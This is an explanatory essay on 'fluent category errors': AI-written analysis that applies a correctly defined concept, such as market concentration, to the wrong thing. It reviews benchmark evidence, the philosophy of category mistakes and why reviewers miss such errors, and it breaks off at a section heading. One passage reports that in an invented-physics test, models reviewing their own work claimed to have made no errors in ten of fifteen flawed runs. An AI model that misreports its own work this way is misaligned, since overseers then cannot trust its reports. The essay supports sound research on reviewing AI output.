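# Fluent category errors in AI analysis and why human reviewers miss them

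## What a fluent category error is

A fluent category error is a well-formed, plausible statement that applies a correctly named concept to something the concept does not fit. The phrase is not an established technical term. Large language models sometimes make these errors when they write analysis, and reviewers must catch them before anyone acts on the analysis.

Suppose an investor asks a model for a report on a company that makes glass jars. Early in the report, the model correctly defines a concentrated market as one in which a few firms make most of the sales. Three pages later, it writes that the jar market is highly concentrated because the company earns 60% of its revenue from one supermarket chain. The 60% figure is accurate, the sentence is grammatical, and heavy reliance on one customer is a real risk. But that reliance isn't evidence of market concentration, because fifty other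 firms might sell jars too.

The error is easy to make because competition officials and accountants both use the word "concentration". Following the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, American competition officials calculate a market's concentration from the shares that competing firms hold in it. In company accounts, the word can refer to a firm's reliance on a few customers. Velo3D, a maker of 3D printers, has a note headed "Customer Concentration" that lists each customer who accounts for more than a tenth of its revenue or of the money customers owe it. Both uses are correct, but the model in the jar report presents a fact about customer concentration as if it were about market concentration.

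A statement must meet three conditions to count as a fluent category error. One is that the writer names the concept correctly, using the established term and, if the text gives a definition, the right one. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues had scientists question a model about the scientists' own papers, and one of the answers fails this condition. Asked about "BVI noise", the model expanded the letters as "boundary value problem", when the paper meant "blade vortex interaction", and based the rest of its answer on that mistake. The answer doesn't count because the model started with the wrong concept rather than misusing the right one.

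The sentence must also be well formed, and plausible to someone who knows the subject and reads at ordinary speed. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts faulty citations into nine types. One of these, the "tortured phrase", is not a fluent category error because such a reader notices the odd wording at once, as when a writer uses "human-made consciousness" instead of the standard term "artificial intelligence".

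Finally, the thing described must be of the wrong kind for the concept, in the broad sense that it lacks a feature the concept's definition requires. The mismatch may be large, as with the jars, or small, as when someone calls a poem a haiku though it has one syllable too many. Tests of how models use concepts include both, so a stricter definition of category error would leave out much of the evidence.

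### Ryle's category mistake

The name draws on philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake". He used it to attack the idea that the mind is a ghostly thing inside the body. Ryle (1949), in *Descartes' myth*, describes a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is. The visitor has put the university in the same class as a library, when it is just the way all those places work together. A foreigner in another of Ryle's examples makes the same mistake when, after watching a cricket match and learning what the bowlers and batsmen do, they ask which player supplies the team spirit.

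These people do not yet know how to use the words. Ryle was more interested in people who use a concept correctly in familiar situations but misplace it when they reason abstractly. He imagines a student of politics who knows what Parliament, the Home Office and the Church of England are, yet gets stuck when asked how the Home Office relates to the British Constitution, as if the constitution were one more institution. That student is the closest thing in Ryle to a model that defines market concentration and then misapplies it, but the resemblance is only partial. In the introduction to the same book, *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) remarks that many people "can talk sense with concepts but cannot talk sense about them". They use a word properly but could not state its rules, whereas the model in the jar example can state the rules but misuses the word.

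The present use of the term is also looser than Ryle's. His examples are immediately absurd, while the jar sentence is merely false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have no agreed definition of a category mistake, but it distinguishes the oddity of "The number two is blue" from ordinary falsehood. "Two is odd" gives the number a property it cannot have, but it doesn't sound like a category mistake. By that standard, the jar sentence, like "Two is odd", is false but not a category mistake.

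Ryle's own test gives the same result. He noticed that joining terms of different types produces a joke, as when a woman comes home "in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair". The sentence "the market is concentrated and the supplier depends on one customer" does not sound like a joke, and it could even be true of some market. A reader cannot detect the error from the wording alone and has to know what concentration measures.

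Ryle's serious targets were harder to see than his teaching examples. Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, describes them as errors that, once somebody points them out, "everybody can scoff at but few can avoid being poisoned by". Even the absurdity in Ryle's cases may need pointing out, and a fluent category error may contain no absurdity. A reader who learns of the jar mistake, for example, just corrects it.

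### Telling it apart from other errors

A fabrication is a made-up fact, figure or source, which a reader can expose by looking it up. For example, the model that Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied referred to table 19 of a paper that had four tables. Fabrications can still go unnoticed. Liu and colleagues cite a count of nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. The papers' authors missed these references, and peer reviewers presumably did too.

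An arithmetic slip is a mistake in calculating from correct inputs. If the jar company's three largest customers pay it 40, 25 and 10 million dollars, and the model gives the total as 85 million, anyone with a calculator can find the error.

A misquoted source is real but does not support the claim attributed to it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a study in which 30% of participants reported side effects, but which is cited as reporting 50%. In their subtler example, a later author reports a finding about Twitter as true of all social media. People made such mistakes long before language models did. A 2015 review of the medical literature, which Liu and colleagues cite, estimated that about a quarter of quotations were faulty. A checker finds these errors by comparing the claim with the original passage. In the jar report, that comparison would reveal no error, because the company's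 accounts do give 60%.

A checker cannot establish that a disputable judgement is an error. For example, economists may disagree over whether jars compete with tins and cartons, and so over whether the relevant market is jars or food packaging, even if they share a definition of concentration and accept the same sales figures.

A two-step test helps with borderline cases. The checker first replaces the term with its definition and rereads the sentence, leaving every name, figure and quotation unchanged. The jar sentence becomes "a few firms make most of the sales of jars, because this company earns 60% of its revenue from one chain", and the second clause does not support the first. The checker then asks what the smallest correction would change. If a new figure, name or quotation would make the sentence true, the error is in that detail. If all of those can stay and only the concept has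 to be replaced, the sentence is a fluent category error. If informed people who agree on the definition and the facts still disagree about the answer, it is a matter of judgement.

In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, one scientist asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", meaning normal running. The system engages only in a crash, but the model answered as though a crash could count as nominal operation. If "normal running" replaces the term, the answer stops making sense, and there is no figure or name to correct. The researchers classify this as a misread question, but it is also a fluent category error. Another scientist asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, and the model described what such optics are like and what they are for. That answer was useless, but it was not a fluent category error, because most of it was true and it applied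 its terms to the right things.

Some sentences need more than the test. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), researchers altered manuscripts, one of which then read "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant only if p, a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no real difference, is below 0.05. So either the number or the word is wrong. Here the number is wrong, because the researchers added it to a sound sentence. If the analysis had produced 0.08, "significantly" would be wrong instead. A reader cannot tell which from the sentence alone and has to check the results.

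The test also depends on having the right definition. A local definition is the special meaning that one document or community gives to a familiar word. If the jar report had said at the start that "concentration" would mean reliance on large customers, a later sentence calling the company highly concentrated would have been correct. Even with written definitions, people do not always agree on how to classify errors. The two researchers who built the collection for Liu and colleagues each relabelled citations that the other had distorted, 49 in all. Their agreement was 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

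### How people check AI analysis

Few organisations can read everything a model writes with full attention, so reviewers usually do a spot check, judging the whole from a sample of statements or documents. A spot check is meant to estimate the prevalence of errors, which is the share of statements that contain one. Its result also depends on the reviewer's detection rate, which is the share of real errors the reviewer flags, and false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct statements the reviewer wrongly flags. In ordinary work nobody knows the true number of errors, so nobody can calculate a detection rate. To measure it, researchers add known mistakes, called planted errors, to a text and count how many the reviewers find.

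Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports March 2026 research on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

Scalable oversight is a set of methods meant to let people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided, for instance by having a second model criticise what the first one wrote.

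### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about fluent category errors in particular, and not just about errors, runs as follows.

1. Models misapply concepts that they can define.
2. Such errors give readers few warning signs.
3. Reviewers therefore find them less often than other errors.
4. So spot checks understate how many there are.

Tests in which a model must define a concept and then use it bear directly on the claim about models. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They use the term "potemkin" for the failure they found, in which a model correctly answers the questions that people take as proof of understanding but then fails to use the concept correctly. The seven models they tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are now old, so the result shows that the failure exists but not how common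 it is today. The tasks were also separate exercises, and none required a long report.

The most relevant evidence for the claim that these errors give readers few warning signs comes from the psychology of reading. Psychologists study the semantic illusion, in which a reader fails to notice a wrong word that is close in meaning to the right one, despite knowing the right one. Writers on AI have mostly offered arguments. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that a person who makes one calculus mistake will probably make others, and will often answer "I don't know" to related questions. A model's mistakes are scattered, and it states them as confidently as its correct answers. A reviewer who has learned to judge colleagues' work by clustered mistakes and admissions of ignorance lacks those cues when judging a model's. *Plausibility as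 Failure* (2025) adds that users tend to overestimate the reliability of models' answers, and that fluent speech strengthens their impression of talking to a human.

All of this applies to nearly every error a model makes. Axios also reports that users miss convincing false answers, but the published errors it describes are false or misattributed quotations, in a book and a news story, that a search could have exposed. If misapplied concepts are harder to notice than invented quotations, the more specific reason must be that they appear among accurate figures and there is nothing to look up.

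Testing whether reviewers find category errors less often than other errors requires studies that measure detection rates for several types of error under the same conditions. Some such studies exist for AI reviewers. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), models found 40 to 50% of factual errors and 9 to 18% of contextual ones, depending on the review setup. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on faulty citations, and the models had the most trouble with the types that require an understanding of meaning. Both results are consistent with the idea that category errors are harder to find, but the reviewers were AI models, and the harder errors in each study were not quite the same as misapplied concepts.

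Martin-Boyle and colleagues found nearly the opposite with human reviewers. Ten scientists read a model's answers to questions about their own papers, first without a checklist of error types and then with one. Without the checklist, all ten noticed places where the model had misinterpreted a paper. Only one noticed false citation details, and only because the model had got the scientist's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight did. This is a problem for the argument, since without the checklist the scientists noticed errors of meaning more readily than fabrications.

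The result has several limitations. Few readers are as well equipped to judge a paper as its author. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, is small by current standards, and its misreadings may have been cruder than those of a newer system. "Misinterpretation" covers much more than misapplied concepts. The figures also count scientists who noticed at least one error of a given type, and nobody knew how many errors there were to find, so they don't give a detection rate. Still, what reviewers miss probably depends a good deal on what they already know and what they have been told to look for.

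If reviewers find half the errors in a sample and raise no false alarms, a spot check will estimate prevalence at about half its true value. This is true of any error that reviewers sometimes miss, so spot checks could understate fluent category errors even if reviewers found them as readily as other errors. If reviewers find them less readily, the check also distorts the apparent proportions of different errors. Someone who catches most of the wrong figures but few of the misapplied concepts will conclude that the model mainly gets figures wrong. False alarms raise the estimate, and enough of them can make it too high. To find out whether spot checks understate or overstate errors in a given kind of analysis, one would need the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, both from the same reviewers on the same kind of text, and a large enough sample.

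## Defining a concept and applying it

The argument's first premise is that models misapply concepts they can define. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this on 32 concepts. They also proposed a theory of why an exam that works on people can fail to reveal the problem in a model, and they used that theory to decide what counted as a failure.

### Why an exam can mislead about a model

No exam can ask every question about a concept. A teacher who asks a student to define a haiku and judge a poem or two assumes the student could judge thousands of others. Mancoridis and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

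Formally, X is the set of all strings of text that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, c, is correct. The set H contains every interpretation a person might hold, which means c and all the usual human mistakes. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings that exposes all those mistakes, meaning that if f is in H and f(x) = c(x) for every x in S, then f = c.

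To keep the haiku example small, suppose people understand the concept in only three ways. Some know the correct rule, some believe the pattern is 5-8-5, and some think any three-line poem counts. Suppose also that a model uses a rule no person holds and checks only the first two lines. The three groups and the model would judge three poems as follows.

| Interpretation | Is a 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 5-8-5 poem? | Is a 5-7-6 poem? |
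|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | Yes | No | No |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
| Person who accepts any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model that ignores the third line | Yes | No | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set on its own, since only people with the correct rule reject it. The model also rejects it and passes the exam, but then accepts the 5-7-6 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with c on a whole keystone set but differs from c elsewhere, and they call each string on which it differs a potemkin. The other two poems together also form a keystone set, and the model would have failed that exam. Either exam would work for human students, but the model's result depends on which one the teacher picks.

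Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone set is a valid test for models if models can hold the same interpretations as people, though it would be enough for every model's interpretation to be one that some person could hold. A single potemkin shows that this condition fails. A model that answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions correctly should still do about as well on another sample of the same kind. But it is risky to use that score to predict how well the model will do different work, such as writing a report on the jar market.

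### The benchmark and its results

In their benchmark, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the initial sign that a model understood a concept. They tested 32 concepts, made up of 12 literary techniques, such as analogy, nine ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models each defined all 32, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. They then measured how often each model failed to use the concepts it had defined correctly.

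The model had three kinds of task. In classification, it had to judge whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it had to write an instance that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and using dialogue and the word "gravity". In editing, it had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for example by filling in the missing part of a haiku. In one failure, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote a verse that did not rhyme. When the researchers asked about the verse, the model seemed to recognise that the words did not rhyme.

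The published failure rates are 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing, but these figures are on different scales. Random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification error to make guessing score 1. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples. The researchers did not double the other two figures, so 0.40 means the models failed 40% of those tasks.

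Classification is the closest of the three to a fluent category error. A model that describes the jar market as concentrated has in effect classified it, even though the prompt didn't include a yes-or-no question.

A model that fails these tasks could have a stable but wrong idea of the concept, or no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models, the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, write five instances and five non-instances of every concept. In a separate query, each model judged whether the text it had written was an instance of the concept. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, which is doubled to give the published incoherence score of 0.22. On game theory, Claude 3.5 contradicted itself slightly more often than it would have by guessing at random. The test cannot detect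 a stable mistake, since a model that wrote a 5-8-5 poem as a haiku and then called it a haiku would count as coherent.

The last test was automatic. A model answered a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. If the answer was right, the model wrote five more questions about the same concept, answered them, and made a second version of each answer with a subtle error. Then it graded the answers. Mancoridis and colleagues counted a potemkin whenever the model rejected an answer it had written as correct or accepted one it had written as incorrect. The published rate of 0.62 is again doubled, so about 31% of the grades were mismatches of this kind.

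They call this figure a lower bound. They reason that if a model rejects its own correct answer, it misunderstood the concept when grading, and if it rejects its own wrong answer, it misunderstood the concept when answering. The test misses cases in which the model makes a mistake and then approves it, so the true rate should be higher. But this follows only if every unexpected grade comes from a misunderstood concept. A model could also make an arithmetic mistake or fail to insert an error when told to. It is therefore safer to read the 31% as a measure of how often models disagree with themselves than as a minimum for how often they misunderstand concepts.

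| Test | Published rate | Actual share of failures | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 (doubled) | 28% | 24–33% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% | 23–62% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 29–52% |
| Incoherence | 0.22 (doubled) | 11% | 2–32% |
| Automatic test | 0.62 (doubled) | 31% | 18–43% |

The last two rows rank the models differently, so these tests don't seem to measure a single quantity. o3-mini almost never contradicted itself about its own examples, yet about a third of its grades in the automatic test were unexpected. Gemini 2.0 had the highest rate in the automatic test but one of the lower rates of incoherence.

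### Objections to the benchmark

The most serious gap is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to people. They say that no human would give the models' combinations of right and wrong answers, but they support this with a handful of examples, which they selected because people would not typically make those mistakes.

People also learn definitions by heart and then fail to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* notes that even for humans, academic exams do not always reflect a student's true abilities. If many students can define a haiku but not recognise one, a correct definition isn't reliable evidence of understanding in people either, and the models' failures look less strange. The models would be no better at applying concepts, but there would be less reason to think that a reviewer's experience with human colleagues is a poor guide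 to a model's mistakes.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated a harder exam, in which a model had to correctly define a concept and classify several examples, and checked whether models that passed could answer ten further questions correctly. Adding questions to the exam improved the results only modestly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, has only about a 35% chance of doing so.

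Later work is divided on whether models go wrong in the same ways as people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found similar inconsistencies in the everyday reasoning of both. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, the answers of one small model, Gemma 4 12B, tracked individual participants' answers as closely as the participants tracked themselves. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) instead found that 21 models, when listing the properties of abstract concepts, mentioned inner states less than people do and verbal associations more. The models' answers matched each other well but matched people's poorly, and larger models did no better. Neither study checked whether people who can define a concept can also use it, so there is still no human baseline for that ability.

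Another objection is that some of the models' "errors" on psychological biases may be reasonable disagreements with the answer key. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired psychologists through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, to say whether each post showed particular biases. Three psychologists judged each case, and the majority answer became the correct one. It is often debatable whether a stranger's post shows catastrophizing or a fair reading of a bad situation. Claude 3.5's results are consistent with the objection, since it had no failures when it wrote or edited examples of the biases but disagreed with the psychologists on about 31% of the Reddit cases.

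Disagreement over labels cannot explain all of the errors, however. Averaged over the seven models, the classification error was about 35% for psychological biases, 27% for literary techniques and 21% for game theory. Game theory leaves much less room for such disagreement, because economics doctoral students wrote the examples and the concepts have mathematical definitions. The incoherence test avoids the problem because it compares a model's answers only with each other.

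Some of the samples are also very small. Each model wrote one response per concept in the generation task, so its rate for game theory is based on nine responses at most. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all of theirs. The assignments were hard, such as building a table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, and a model could understand Pareto optimality and still get the table wrong. The editing task has more data, but 630 of its 791 results come from game theory, so the overall figure is weak evidence about the other two fields.

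The 94.2% for definitions may also make the models look better than they are, since writing a good definition is easier than recognising a bad one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would accept definitions of technical terms that had been altered to make them wrong. All the models accepted 69 of the altered definitions. One alteration removed a few words from the definition of a standby component, so that it no longer specified which part had to fail before the standby took over. Sometimes a model identified the problem in its written reasoning but still accepted the definition.

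### Evidence from newer models

The models in the benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models. Outdated models are a common problem in AI research. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and found that the typical paper tested models well behind the best available at the time. They had to estimate many of the test dates, and the gap was only about a third as large among papers that gave the date. They also point out that only rerunning a test can show whether a newer model would change the result.

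Some 2026 studies test whether a model can follow a rule it has stated. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) invented worlds with their own laws so that models could not rely on remembered answers. In the hardest, Decay World, every directly measurable quantity, such as a spring's swing or a cup's temperature, shrinks by 1% per second. The models had to infer this rule from ten observations, such as a spring's swing falling from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds. They then put the rule in usable form, predicted new cases, and reviewed their own work, with a fresh session for each stage.

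Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each went through this five times and made 60 numerical predictions in total. All 60 had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. Zhang reports that in the wrong ones, the model had typically described a constant percentage loss per second correctly, but then calculated as if energy were what decays and used ordinary physics to convert energy to the quantity in question.

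In ordinary physics, the spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing. If the energy falls by 1% per second, the swing falls by only about 0.5% per second, and after 100 seconds it would be about 6 cm, not 3.7 cm. A reader who checked only that the answer included a 1% loss and that the spring was slowing down would miss the error.

Not all of the 23 are cases of a model misapplying a rule it had right. In eight of the 15 runs, the model did not work out the full rule, most often because it missed that a single rate covers everything. It found the rule and wrote it up correctly in only three runs, and in each of those it then got at least one prediction wrong.

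In a simpler invented world, where a push sets an object's speed instead of its acceleration, none of the 45 numerical predictions combined the right direction with a size taken from ordinary physics. This error may appear only when a model has to apply one unfamiliar rule to springs, heat, spinning tops and orbits, though five runs per model are too few to confirm this. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) also says that models often revert to trained patterns when a new rule contradicts them, but it gives this as a reason for its tests, not as a result. Business reports use familiar concepts, so the tendency to revert could be weaker there.

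The models reviewed their own work poorly. All 15 runs in Decay World contained an error, but in ten of them the model reported that it had made none.

Results on real engineering problems are different. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of exam-style problems for which a program computes every intermediate step, and a 2026 revision covers recent models. Engineers, three to each answer, classified 137 answers marked wrong from four of these models by the most fundamental kind of error they found in each. The table counts an error as conceptual if the model invented something, set the problem up wrongly or used the wrong formula. A few answers had other faults, such as a wrong sign, or turned out to be right.

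| Model | Wrong answers read | Calculation errors | Conceptual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39 | 29 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 39 | 28 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40 | 18 | 18 |

Calculation slips clearly outnumbered conceptual errors in three of the models and tied with them in gpt-oss-20b, the weakest. Conceptual errors made up 8% of the engineers' verdicts on easy problems, 33% on intermediate ones and 34% on advanced ones. Use of the wrong formula or principle, the category closest to a misapplied concept, rose more steadily, from 3% to 17% to 28%.

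These are shares of wrong answers, which were rare for the better models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored about 99% across the whole benchmark, so a strong recent model seldom misapplies a concept when a problem supplies the numbers and has one right answer. An analyst's report is harder in that the writer also has to decide which concepts apply to the facts.

Reviewers who read only wrong answers miss right answers that rest on a misstated rule. To test whether anything would catch these errors, Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct final answers. Their automatic numerical checks flagged none. Four AI judges were much better at catching planted arithmetic errors than misstated rules. Grok 4.6, the best of them, caught 52 of 60 arithmetic errors but only 22 of 60 misstated rules, while Claude Opus 4.5 caught 43 and 8, respectively. No judge flagged a step that the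 researchers hadn't changed.

This is useful evidence for the later premise that reviewers find conceptual errors less often than other errors, because the same judges looked for both kinds under the same conditions. But the judges were AI reviewers. A misstated rule is also nearly the reverse of a fluent category error, since the model states the rule wrongly but gets the right result.

Newer models still contradict themselves. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven of them on probabilities that should fit together. The chance of rain, for example, must equal the chance of rain with wind plus the chance of rain without it. When a question supplied all the numbers, the average mismatch was close to zero for every model, so the models could do the calculation. But when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, four of them showed a mismatch that persisted however the researchers worded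 the question. It was small for the GPT model and much larger for Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek.

### What a misapplication shows about understanding

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle also separates knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A boy who could recite the rules of chess but could not make the right moves would know that bishops move diagonally without knowing how to play. Ryle denies that knowing how to do something comes from consulting the rules one knows. He argues that choosing a rule and applying it sensibly also takes intelligence, so if acting intelligently always meant consulting a rule, each rule would require another, without end.

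The jar report is a small example of the same difficulty. The definition of a concentrated market does not include a warning that a figure for one firm's customers is irrelevant, and no definition could list every irrelevant figure, so the writer has to recognize the irrelevance without one.

Some researchers now use Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how to describe a gap in models' abilities. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) set models problems about competing sellers who must choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but carried one out only once in 135 attempts. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and when the task was organised in one particular way, it carried out a correct strategy as often as it described one, about 26% of the time. Both models usually got the description wrong too, so much of what they lacked was knowing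 that. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), which tests whether models can follow expert investors' methods, also reports a gap between describing a procedure and carrying it out.

The engineering benchmark offers a rough way to distinguish not knowing an equation from failing to apply it, because the researchers also gave models the equations they needed. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b rose from 81% to 88%, partly because it left fewer answers blank. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini barely changed, so not knowing the equations apparently caused few of their errors.

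Philosophers disagree about whether the distinction between knowing how and knowing that is as fundamental as Ryle thought. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge, namely knowing that a certain way of doing it works. On their view, the model behind the jar report might lack one more fact. A reviewer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the sentence needs the same correction either way.

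One misapplication does not show that a model is unable to apply a concept. Ryle observed that a single bull's-eye might be luck, so judging a marksman requires looking at other shots, and the same is true of a single miss. A model that misclassifies one market in fifty can apply the concept about as well as most analysts, while one that misclassifies every second market cannot, even if both define it perfectly. Judging current models therefore requires their error rates, which are missing.

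Tyler Burge's 1979 essay *Individualism and the Mental* raises the different question of what a person is talking about when he misapplies a word. Burge imagines a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that it is in his wrists and fingers. The patient tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The patient accepts this and asks what else might be wrong.

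Burge holds that the patient had a false belief about arthritis all along, rather than a true belief involving his own concept, one that covers both joints and thighs. His reason is that the patient, when corrected, treats the doctor as having told him something about his illness and doesn't reply that he was using the word in his own way. To strengthen the point, Burge imagines the same man, with the same history, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments of the thigh. There his words would express a different belief, which could be true, so what he believes depends partly on how the people around him use the word.

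The patient's mistake is a good example of the human misunderstandings in Mancoridis and colleagues' set H. He has one wrong idea of where arthritis can occur, and he applies it consistently. If the doctor had asked him to define the disease, his answer would have exposed the mistake. A potemkin would be a patient who said that arthritis affects only the joints and a minute later complained of arthritis in his thigh. Burge's case does not show how to interpret this second patient.

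It does help with the jar report. If words in a report have their established public meaning, the model's sentence is about market concentration and is false, even if the model had some private notion of concentration in mind.

Whether Burge's reasoning extends to a language model is open to dispute. His patient belongs to a community of speakers, cares about being understood and defers to his doctor, and it is not obvious that a model does any of this in the same sense. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects both the view that models think like humans and the view that they understand nothing, and credits current models with substantial working understanding in limited areas but not with the human, experiential kind. On that view, a correct definition early in a report is some evidence that the model can use the concept, but a reviewer still has to check each sentence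 that applies it.

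## Concentration and other words with several meanings

To check how a sentence uses a term, a reviewer has to know which meaning belongs there. "Concentration" has at least four meanings in professional use, and each involves dividing different quantities.

| Meaning | Divide this | By this |
|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | One firm's sales in a market | All firms' sales in that market |
| Customer concentration | A supplier's revenue from one customer | The supplier's total revenue |
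| Portfolio concentration | The value of one investment | The value of the whole portfolio |
| Chemical concentration | The amount of a dissolved substance | The volume of the solution |

A chemical concentration has units, such as grams per litre, so few people would mistake it for a market share. Market, customer and portfolio concentration all use percentages that add up to 100, and one company can appear in all three. A maker of bottle caps might have 5% of its market, get 70% of its revenue from one customer, and account for 2% of a pension fund's investments. Someone who sees only the percentages cannot tell which kind of concentration each one refers to.

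### The index and its thresholds

American competition officials usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, where the index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and approaches zero when the market has many small firms.

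Squaring the shares makes large firms count for much more than small ones. If a market has n equal firms, each has a share of 100/n percent, so the index is n × (100/n)², or 10,000/n. Dividing 10,000 by any index value therefore gives the number of equal firms that would produce it. The market in the example is about as concentrated as one with 3.8 equal firms.

Officials generally consider a market moderately concentrated if its index is between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated above that. A market of five equal firms is therefore highly concentrated (2,000), and one of six equal firms is moderately concentrated (1,667).

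The thresholds matter most when companies want to merge. If firms with shares a and b combine, (a + b)² replaces a² + b², and the index rises by 2ab. A merger between a firm with 20% and one with 5% adds 200 points. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, the Department of Justice presumes that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption with evidence.

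Officials used thresholds of 1,000 and 1,800 from 1982 until 2010, when they raised them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the presumption then required an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200. The 2023 guidelines restored the older figures. WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) recounts speculation that the new administration would revoke the guidelines, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in February 2025 that they remained in effect.

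If a model still uses 2,500, a reviewer can find the factual error by looking up the guidelines and correct it by replacing one number. That kind of check would not reveal the error in the next example.

### The right formula with the wrong shares

Suppose a bottle-cap maker gets 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of its revenue from its four customers. It competes with nineteen other firms, and all twenty have equal sales. A model writes that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage shares, is 5,200, and that the market is therefore highly concentrated.

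A reviewer could check this sentence in several ways and find nothing wrong. The definition of the index matches the official one. The arithmetic is correct, since 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 5,200. The four percentages match the company's accounts and add up to 100. The Department of Justice treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The reviewer will notice the error only by asking what the percentages are shares of. The index measures market concentration when it is calculated from competing firms' shares of a market, but these are four customers' shares of one firm's revenue. The twenty competing firms have 5% each, so the market's index is 20 × 5² = 500, half the level at which officials begin to call a market moderately concentrated. The reviewer can check this by writing out the largest share in full, as "70% of this company's revenue comes from one customer," which contains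 no information about the company's competitors.

The figure of 5,200 is still useful as a measure of customer concentration. It means the company's revenue is about as concentrated as if it came from two equal customers. But officials chose the 1,800 threshold for markets, so it doesn't show how many customers a supplier needs.

The mistake could also lead an investor to the wrong decision. Firms in a highly concentrated market have few rivals, which may allow them to raise prices. The cap maker's main customer, however, could demand a discount, because it has nineteen other suppliers to turn to. The figure of 5,200 would also mislead anyone considering a merger into thinking that the market was already far above the threshold. If two of the twenty firms combined, the actual index would rise by 2 × 5 × 5 = 50, to 550, and neither presumption would apply.

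The model's conclusion could still be true by luck, because a market's index depends on where its boundaries are. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (Snyder, 2024), a teaching note, illustrates this with Jeff Bezos's statement to Congress that Amazon had less than 1% of a worldwide retail market of $25 trillion. In a narrower market, such as online shopping in one country, Amazon's share would be much larger. If transport costs limited buyers in the cap maker's region to two firms with equal shares, the regional market would have an index of 5,000 and be highly concentrated, but the customer percentages would still not be evidence of that. A reviewer who knows the region might accept the sentence because its conclusion sounds right.

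### Words that a document redefines

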